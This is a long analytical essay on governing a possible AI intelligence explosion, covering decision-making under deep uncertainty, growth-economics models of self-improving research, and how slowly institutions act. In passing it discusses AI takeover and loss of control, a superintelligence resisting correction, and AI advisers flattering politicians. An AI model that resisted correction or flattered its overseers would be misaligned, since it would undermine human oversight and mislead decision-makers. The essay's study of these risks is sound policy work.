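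*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes control as a mixture of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. According to the article, the social conditions that produce this mixture are in tension with those that produce knowledge of the risk. The tension is clearest for political support, since voters seldom demand action on a harm that nobody has suffered yet.

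Collingridge advised decision-makers who did not know the consequences of their choices to keep some control by preferring choices they could correct. Errors in such choices would show up quickly, do limited damage in the meantime, and be cheap to fix. Later writers have tended to overlook this advice. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars of responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. Applied to AI research, the advice favours having people review each new system before it helps to build the next one, because a company that skips this review to save time loses a chance to correct mistakes.

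An intelligence explosion would make the dilemma worse. Cars took decades to become entrenched, and governments did eventually regulate their exhaust. If AI systems improve within months, there may be very little time between seeing the harm and losing control. Collingridge also assumed that late correction is expensive, but correcting a superintelligence that resists might be impossible. On the other hand, people know more at the early stage than they did with cars, because they have been describing the loss of control over intelligent machines since Good's time.

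*Technological Revolutions: Ethics and Policy in the Dark* (2007), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers how anyone can assess a technological revolution before it happens. This is hard because long-term effects are unpredictable, it is unclear how far human choices steer a revolution, and a revolution may change the culture, and perhaps even the human nature, by which people would judge it. Bostrom also discusses crucial considerations, which are facts or arguments that would reverse a conclusion about what to do. These are a worse problem than ordinary uncertainty about how much good a policy will do. People can respond to ordinary uncertainty by starting small, but if they don't know whether a policy will do good or harm, they have no obvious direction in which to start.

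Slowing AI research might give institutions more time to prepare, but so, less obviously, might speeding up part of it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that faster research on algorithms now would use up some of the available software improvements before AI takes over the research. The later explosion could then make less progress before computing power held it back. They list this alongside regulation and a secure lead for responsible countries as possible ways of slowing the peak rate of progress. To choose between slowing research down and speeding it up, a planner would need to know how much room for software improvement remains.

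Bostrom had earlier proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. This takes less foresight than a full forecast. A government can want a good vaccine platform in place before an engineered pathogen appears, even if it doesn't know what year that will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea within AI. They don't think the order in which companies build AI products is inevitable, and they would like forecasting and argument-checking tools to be in use before an intelligence explosion begins.

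### Choosing across many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American policy research organisation, set out a more systematic method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It addresses deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision cannot agree on how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The usual procedure is to agree on a best forecast and then choose the policy that does best under it, but under deep uncertainty this mostly leads to an argument about the forecast.

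The RAND method starts with the proposed policies. Analysts write a computer model with many uncertain inputs and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those inputs. They look for futures in which a policy fails badly, change the policy to deal with them, and run it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another policy would do better in any one of them. Lempert and his colleagues applied this method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Fixed targets failed in many futures. A kind of trigger plan, which set a near-term target and relaxed it if the cost ran too high, held up much better.

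Analysts often judge policies by regret, which is the difference between a policy's loss in a given future and the loss from the best policy for that future. In a simple example with invented numbers, a government faces either a slow future, in which AI advances at a pace that institutions can follow, or a fast one, in which an intelligence explosion occurs. It can wait, prepare, or halt AI development.

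| | Loss in slow future | Loss in fast future | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Halt | 60 | 10 | 60 |

In the slow future, waiting is best, with a loss of 0, so preparing brings a regret of 5 and halting a regret of 60. In the fast future, halting is best, with a loss of 10, so waiting brings a regret of 90 and preparing a regret of 30. Preparing therefore has the smallest worst-case regret, at 30. The government can reach this answer without estimating how likely the fast future is.

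If it does have an estimate, it can compare average losses. Let p be the probability of the fast future. Waiting costs 100p on average, and preparing costs 5(1 − p) + 40p. Preparing is better when

5(1 − p) < 60p

which is true whenever p is above 5/65, or about 8%. Above roughly 65%, halting becomes better still. Two officials who put the chance of a fast future at 10% and 60% could therefore agree to prepare, although they disagree about almost everything else.

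The result depends heavily on the 40, which assumes that preparation prevents most of the damage. Suppose instead that preparation barely works and the loss in the fast future is 98 even with it. Preparing now then beats waiting only if 5(1 − p) < 2p, which requires p to be above about 71%. But halting already beats waiting above 40%, and by 71% it is much better than either, so preparation this weak is never the best choice. With these invented figures, preparation has to prevent at least 7.5% of the damage to be the best choice at some probability. Someone who expects a fast future but thinks plans are useless and someone who expects a slow future could both reasonably decline to prepare.

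Minimising the worst regret also has the well-known weakness that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. If the loss is still 98 but the government cannot halt AI development, as Vinge believed, waiting has a worst regret of 2 and preparing has a worst regret of 5, so waiting looks better. If halting is an option, the figures become 90 for waiting and 88 for preparing, so preparing looks better, although neither option has changed. Planners therefore need to establish whether a halt is available before they calculate the regrets. A halt by one country might lead to a loss closer to 100 than to 10 if its rivals carried on.

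Computers can test a policy against a million futures, but people have to write the model that generates those futures, so it will leave out any that nobody imagined. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the technical and intellectual changes of the last hundred years happening in the decade after 1925, and they admit that many of those changes were nowhere near foreseeable. The RAND method is better suited to the period leading up to superintelligence, when the unknowns are things like the speed of progress, the number of leading companies and how much they disclose. It can do little with the period beyond Vinge's barrier except classify it as very good, very bad or somewhere in between.

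### What can wait for better machines

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many people who expect superintelligence hold some version of the view that the only thing worth working on now is alignment, which means making machines do what people intend. On this view, if the machines are hostile to human interests, they will take over and no other policy will matter. If they are aligned, they can solve the remaining problems better than we can, so preparing for those problems now would be largely wasted effort.

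MacAskill and Moorhouse accept deferring work on some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, expanding the search by hand today mostly helps patients in the years before that happens. They would also leave most work on advanced nanotechnology until later, while keeping a few experts in the field. But they argue that deferral fails in several situations.

Some problems will arise before AI is capable enough to solve them. AI may become good enough to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it is good enough to help govern that debate. A small group might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a state. The group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this risk probably comes earlier than the risk of a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is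 easier with powerful human accomplices.

Other problems have to be settled before they arise. The norms countries are now forming on autonomous weapons may affect how many drones armies build later. The last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in almost sixty years, so new agreements made in the next few years might still apply when space becomes far more valuable. Long lead times are another reason to act early. Negotiators can take years over a treaty, and a superintelligence would not necessarily speed them up. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may well be those who took office before it. At least at first, they will have to rely on what they already know.

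Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Before the outcome is known, a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly larger world economy to a 20% chance of all of it, but once it has won, it no longer has any reason to sign.

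This works because extra resources are worth less to a country that already has plenty, so a deal can be possible even when governments disagree about who will win. Suppose, for illustration, that each government values a share of the world's resources by its square root. A chance p of getting everything is then worth the same as a guaranteed share of p². If one government thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the other thinks it has a 50% chance, the first will settle for 64% and the second for 25%. That adds up to 89%, so a deal exists even though their estimates cannot both be right. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, they demand 128% between them and there is no deal. An agreement can therefore fail before the race is decided if both sides become confident enough.

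The more serious objection is that an agreement may be unenforceable. A government that controls a superintelligence may be able to break any promise it made earlier, and the losing side would have no court to go to. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very hard, and hope that AI will help with verification. Until somebody explains how, the argument shows that an agreement could be reached early but gives little reason to expect it to last.

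They also want people to prepare to use AI's help. When they wrote, civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Officials who wait to fix the procurement rules might lack good advice in the months that matter most. Even if they have AI advisers, the advice might be bad, since an AI can flatter a politician as easily as a human adviser can. Companies' decisions about how their models should behave could therefore affect later political decisions.

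The test gives a planner a way to sort problems, but someone determined to prepare for everything could conclude that the chance to act on almost any problem will soon pass. It helps that MacAskill and Moorhouse focus much of their attention on measures, such as better-informed officials and better tools for collective decisions, that would be useful for many problems, including ones nobody has thought of. Sceptics of superintelligence also want several of these forms of standing capacity.

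### Resilience without a bet on superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best known of those sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change the world slowly, because organisations have to redesign their work around them and safety-critical industries adopt new methods cautiously. It takes time for better AI methods to become products, and for those products to change how people work. They therefore expect the economic effects to unfold over decades. They also distinguish intelligence from power, and think people can keep control of capable systems through ordinary means such as audits, limited permissions and monitoring.

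They want policy to aim at resilience, by which they mean preparing society before harm occurs so that it can limit the damage. Examples include reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, building technical expertise in government and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Most of these measures would help whether an attack came from a criminal, a state or a runaway machine. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted actors, arguing that such restrictions are hard to enforce and could make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

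Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, so they would not rely on the 8% threshold. The table of regrets avoids this objection because it uses no probabilities, but they could fairly ask why anyone should trust the 100, since a large enough number in one cell will justify nearly any precaution.

The main reply is that resilience works when a society can survive the initial damage and learn from it, as Kurzweil's antivirus engineers did when they improved their software. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to be too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error, and some of their examples, such as a seizure of power, might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this reply assumes the speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse need to prove. The measured acceleration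 of research at Anthropic is some evidence for that speed, but it concerns how quickly a company improves its models. It is little evidence of how quickly hospitals, armies or banks hand over decisions to them, and much of the case for normal technology rests on that slower process.

The two sides have since moved closer. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Both groups agreed that AI will probably behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems exist, and that such systems would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed them in the near future. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one and build the capacity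 to track the industry.

The two camps can support many of the same inspectors, reporting rules and government experts for different reasons. They disagree about measures that have serious downsides if change comes slowly, especially limits on who may build or hold powerful models. In the invented example, they disagree much more about halting than about preparing.

### The case for waiting

Anton Leicht, who thinks superintelligence is likely, raises a different objection in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He argues that governments can make useful policy on superintelligence only after companies have widely deployed human-level AI. Until then, he says, too few voters care for any proposal on the necessary scale to succeed, and policymakers know too little about how superintelligence would work or what risks it would bring. He says the specific proposals made so far were misunderstood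 and mostly turned out not to apply.

Leicht would work now on labour-market policy, on wider international access to AI, and on governments' ability to understand what is happening. He expects human-level AI to disrupt politics before superintelligence arrives, just when the most important decisions come up. Office workers could lose their jobs across whole economies and turn to governments that promise a crackdown. Countries without access to the best AI might fall behind, and a country that feared a rival's coming advantage might attack first. Slow bureaucracies could lose track of the technology. He thinks a calm and competent state would have a better chance of getting superintelligence policy right, whatever the right policy turns out to be.

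Leicht explicitly states his main assumption that a substantial interval will separate the wide deployment of human-level AI from the arrival of superintelligence. He says his argument does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. The order of events also matters. If the self-improvement loop closes while companies are still using their newest systems only internally, superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI has put enough people out of work to get voters' attention.

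The earlier example can express this as a number, again with invented figures. Suppose that a government which waits will receive a clear warning in some fraction q of fast futures, early enough for it to prepare as well as if it had started now. Its average loss from waiting falls from 100p to p(100 − 60q), and preparing now is better only if

5(1 − p) < 60p(1 − q)

If the chance of a fast future is 10%, waiting is better as long as the warning arrives in time in more than a quarter of fast futures. If the chance is 30%, the warning has to arrive in time in about 81% of them. Leicht's advice is therefore sensible for someone who thinks a fast future is unlikely, but the more likely they think it is, the more reliable the warnings have to be.

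A supporter of early work could also reply that rivals may be able to reach agreements only before anyone knows who will win, so waiting for human-level AI would lose that chance. Drafting a law is also much easier than passing one. A legislature that suddenly wants to act will choose from whatever proposals exist, and Leicht himself expects that moment to be chaotic. He can respond that early drafts can also do harm, since a badly received proposal may discredit better ones later. That is a fair objection to publicizing drafts, but it applies less to officials quietly working out which legal powers they would need in an emergency.

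### What theory leaves to evidence

Logic alone shows that people can plan for what they cannot predict. The government in the example has no idea what a superintelligence would do, and it still has a reason to prefer preparing to waiting. Vinge's barrier is a more serious problem for blueprint plans. A treasury cannot draw up a budget for the years after superintelligence unless someone can predict what the machines will be trying to do, and even then the side effects would be hard to foresee.

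The remaining questions are factual ones about how likely a fast future is, how much of the damage preparation would prevent, and how often a warning would come early enough to use. Growth models and forecasting records provide evidence about speed and warning, and past emergencies give some idea of how well preparation works. None of these sources will give precise figures, but the thresholds in the example are far enough apart that rough estimates could be enough to choose between policies.

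The example also leaves out politics by treating the government as a single decision-maker that bears both the loss of 5 and the loss of 100. In practice, those losses may fall on different officeholders.

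## How much time models leave for institutions to act

A government that waits for a warning needs to know how long it would then have to act. Economists have tried to estimate this with equations from growth economics. Their models differ on whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all, but they give timescales that can be compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

### Research that speeds itself up

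The supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues contains one of the simplest versions. It describes a company whose AI systems do all of its research while its stock of computing power stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from better software. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling their number multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, which is less than two if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

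As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more labour. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. So E = kA, and the growth rate becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of software quality now changes the pace in two ways. Twice the labour raises it by 2^λ, and harder ideas lower it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1.

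Suppose that r is 1.5 and that parallel work involves no loss, so λ is 1 and β is two thirds. The growth rate then rises by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, with every doubling, and ten doublings make it ten times as high. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about 3.2 and the third about 2.5. All ten take

4 × (1 − 0.794¹⁰) / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 17 months

The same arithmetic with other values of r shows how much depends on it.

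| r (with λ = 1) | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 17 months | ten times as fast |
| 1 | as long as the last | 40 months | unchanged |
| 0.75 | 1.26 times as long as the last | almost 12 years | a tenth as fast |

Chan and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months for a tenfold pace, by a different route. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averaged from estimates for three fields of AI research, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, and economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. With the same r and a λ of 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months. So although r determines whether progress accelerates, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and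 β.

The 17-month estimate also assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Full automation could raise that pace at once by suddenly adding a large AI workforce, and the tenfold point would then arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process, every day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems produced about half a million tokens doing what would be a day's work for a person. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though the paper allows for a tenfold error either way.

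Papers in this field define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. The first row of the table has an r of 1.5 under one definition and 1.33 under the other. Both definitions put the dividing line at 1.

### What r might be

The best-known estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort, in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals include values well below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

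A count of language papers is a poor measure of research effort because it misses relevant work in other fields. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025, which put r at about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of the inputs and raise r. The two methods put r on opposite sides of the critical value of 1.

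The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only in large training runs. Some of the progress credited to research may therefore be due to growth in computing power, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

The equation may not hold. Economists built it for whole economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. It also ignores differences in researchers' ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that an unlimited supply of GPT-2,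 a barely coherent model from 2019, would change very little. The equation could also underestimate progress, since a few exceptionally able systems might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

### Chips, data and the tasks left over

The basic model leaves out the chips an AI company needs to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how far labour can replace computing power. If labour is an easy replacement, a company short of chips can keep making progress by choosing its experiments more carefully. If labour is only useful alongside more computing power, the fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and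 Wu find implausible.

Whitfill and Wu collected wages, staff numbers and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58, where any value above 1 means the two replace each other easily. But researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models, and those models have kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford, the elasticity fell to roughly zero, which means extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

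They acknowledge that their data are limited. Lacking better figures, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power on research as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The ratio of research to training is 1 to 3 in the assumption and 9 to 1 in the estimate, though the two may define research and training differently.

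Limited computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion even if it slows progress without capping it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input. If only labour grows, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate, so their range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63.

However, limited computing power could prevent what economists would call an explosion and still allow a very large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers a formula in which extra labour can only partly make up for limited computing power. He calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. Legislatures would face a year of progress at the old pace about every twelve days.

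Small experiments can sometimes show what will work in large models, and better methods might make them more informative. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. More efficient software does not obviously help either, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and for the models they imitate in the same proportion, leaving the number of full-size tests a company can run unchanged.

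Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have worked around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a program can test a change and measure the result. In biology, the test may be a slow experiment with a noisy outcome, so AI could improve quickly at AI research but slowly at medicine.

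Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues show what this does with a system whose cost is the sum of two parts:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two parts start out equal and AI can improve only the second, making that part a hundred times as efficient reduces the total resources needed from 2 units to 1.01, so the whole system becomes less than twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on one part of the work and then stalls until AI can help with the rest. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

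Whether such a stall lasts depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: more research from each unit of computing power, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so extra AI labour on the automated ones is a poor substitute for scarce people on the others. It leaves out chip shortages, so it tests only the limit set by the tasks that still need people. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

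### The length of a training run

A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how capable the system that designed it is. The basic equation ignores this delay because it treats improvement as continuous. With an r of 1.5, it predicts infinite software quality less than two months after the tenfold point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a prediction, and most treat the equation as a good fit for a limited period, after which it no longer describes progress well.

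Ord's paper replaces the smooth curve with steps. Each step is a loop in which one system helps to build an improved system, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. If every loop takes at least a month, a year contains at most twelve, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the loops shrink towards zero length fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this is very unlikely.

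Training time matters well before growth approaches infinity. If each training run took three months, only five complete generations would fit into the 17 months of the worked example, so each generation would have to deliver two doublings. Companies can get around this by improving an existing model with further training or better tools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could also make training runs progressively shorter. How far either method can go is unknown.

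Ord expects an explosion to pass through phases. Growth would start at the speed of human research, accelerate as automation shortened the loops, settle at a much faster machine speed once the loops could shrink no further, and level off as the room for improvement ran out. He adds that this pattern would not make the explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise stayed the same, each year would bring a decade of progress.

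### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, economists mostly at American universities and METR, tried to measure whether AI progress could already speed up without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities. The first is how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows by 1%, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a model's capability rises with software efficiency. They put this at about 6.5 on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The feedback loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so one extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

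One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Anthropic's engineers reported that an early 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Estimates from early 2025 had shown no clear gain. The index rose by 16 points over roughly that period, so productivity grew by 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive. On this calculation the loop was not yet sustaining itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

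But a point gained in 2026 probably added more to research than one gained in 2025, because the models had become good enough to take over whole tasks. The latest points could be worth 15% even if the average is 9%. The calculation also assumes that research effort was still growing at its earlier rate, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. The result depends heavily on how much companies spend on running AI programmers, which nobody outside them knows.

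Ord shows that even better data, if it covers a limited range, can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether a loop passes the test may also change from one year to the next, for example if chips run short or a bottleneck is removed. Regulators can therefore use the models to decide what to measure, including the generation times that Ord would like companies to report, but not to predict when an explosion will happen. Any threshold that a trigger plan bases on the models will carry some risk of raising a false alarm and some risk of missing a real explosion.

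### The measured pace

METR's task horizon is the most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues note that if the recent trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. Those tasks would include many AI research projects.

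That extrapolation goes far beyond what METR can currently measure. The longest tasks in its test take a person 16 hours, and METR warns against using the test to estimate longer horizons. Ord adds that the measure resembles the time a machine runs between breakdowns. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never failed at the kinds of computer tasks in the test, but it could still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. A government that wanted to use "a task horizon of one month" as a legal trigger would first have to pay for the development of tasks long enough to measure it.

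Measurements of AI's effect on productivity inside companies vary with what is counted. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. The company's engineers estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold, and technical workers in a METR survey estimated a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. It is easier to produce more code than more results. Anthropic also reported that AI completed 26% of research with only high-level supervision, which is closer to the data needed for the forecasting models. But Anthropic used its own AI models to make the ratings, and a share that cannot exceed 100% is a poor measure of how fast the work is going.

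In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam objects that the rate of progress has not kept rising. This is the right test, because an explosion requires repeated increases in pace, whereas an r of 1 in the table gives a faster but steady pace. METR's later finding of a speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against him, but it compares only two periods at one company. A third, even faster period would be much stronger evidence.

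### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original text had barely considered. Companies were to comply with most of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, but days before that date the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The last of these duties will take effect more than seven years after the proposal.

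Agencies that write detailed rules are not necessarily quicker. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) found in *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* that significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Treaties can take longer. Diplomats in Geneva set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, countries began to sign the convention in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

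Dividing these periods by a doubling time gives a rough idea of how far a technology could advance while an institution works. A doubling time of seven months matches the older pace of METR's task horizon, and one of four months is somewhat slower than the recent pace.

| Process | Length | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential term | 4 years | 12 | 7 |
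| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 10 | 6 |
| AI Act, proposal to last high-risk duties | 7 years 3 months | 22 | 12 |
| Average US workplace safety standard | over 7 years | over 21 | over 12 |
| Chemical weapons ban, working group to entry into force | 17 years | 51 | 29 |

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a president who took office when AI could do one-hour tasks would leave four years later, when it could do tasks of 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. With the older doubling time of seven months, the figure would be about 116 hours, or three working weeks. The three-month difference in doubling time alone would leave the two presidents facing very different decisions.

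This is arithmetic, not a forecast, since the hour doubled 51 times in the bottom row becomes about 250 billion years, many times the age of the universe. Real trends change pace, and a doubling on a benchmark is not a doubling of anything voters would notice. A law also does not become useless every time the technology improves. A rule that gives an inspector access to a company's records may last through many doublings, although one that names a particular technique becomes outdated quickly.

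Governments can also move faster when most of the work is already done. Formal talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on the text of a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the treaty took effect that October.

In the worked example, research reaches ten times its starting pace in 17 months. At that point, a law drafted when the acceleration began and moving on the AI Act's timetable would still be almost two years from entering into force.

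### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* why compressing a century of progress into a decade would be a problem when legislators can't also think and vote ten times as fast. They expect something like this compression because the world's total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI's contribution is comparable to the human one, total research effort will grow much faster.

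If events after 1925 had happened ten times faster, the Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others involved had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

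MacAskill and Moorhouse also reverse the example, imagining that technology advances at its historical speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People, including those on committees, would have to make the same number of momentous decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

Fixed schedules produce the same effect on a small scale. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, even though officials were trying to hurry. One possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Fifteen days hardly matter in a normal approval, but if progress were ten times faster, as much would happen in that time as now happens in five months.

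### Slower effects and faster governments

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, and physical work could further delay the effects of an intelligence explosion. New drugs need trials, new materials need factories and supply chains, and both need permits. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints might keep even generally superhuman systems from speeding up technology much. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Local opposition also slows the supply of computing power. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United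 States in the first three months of 2026.

These delays would give legislatures time to deal with unemployment or new medicines, which spread only as fast as firms and hospitals change. They give less protection against harms that spread by themselves. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself, while health workers have to give a vaccine to one person at a time. A cyberattack needs no factory, though the defence can also run at machine speed. The time available therefore depends on the danger, and slow adoption of AI in most industries is weak evidence of how long institutions have to act on the fastest dangers.

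AI might also speed up government. It could draft bills, compare thousands of public comments, model the effects of a tax and check whether a company had complied with a rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligent advisers could help a great deal, but that human brains and institutional timetables would still limit the pace. The two-part formula for software also applies here. Suppose that drafting and analysis took half of the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, and that AI could do all of that work instantly. The other half, in which governments bargain and parliaments vote, would still take 19.5 months, which is longer than the 17 months needed to reach a tenfold pace in the worked example.

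## How forecasts have fared, and what budgets and markets assume

The growth models do not give a date for an intelligence explosion, so planners who want a date have to rely on forecasters. Kurzweil is a natural forecaster to start with because he has published dated predictions for decades. If the law of accelerating returns works as he claims, his dates should be more accurate than other people's.

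### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded the predictions for 2009 himself. He counted 147 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%. He gave the same figure to Fortune (2017) and named self-driving cars by 2009 as one of his misses.

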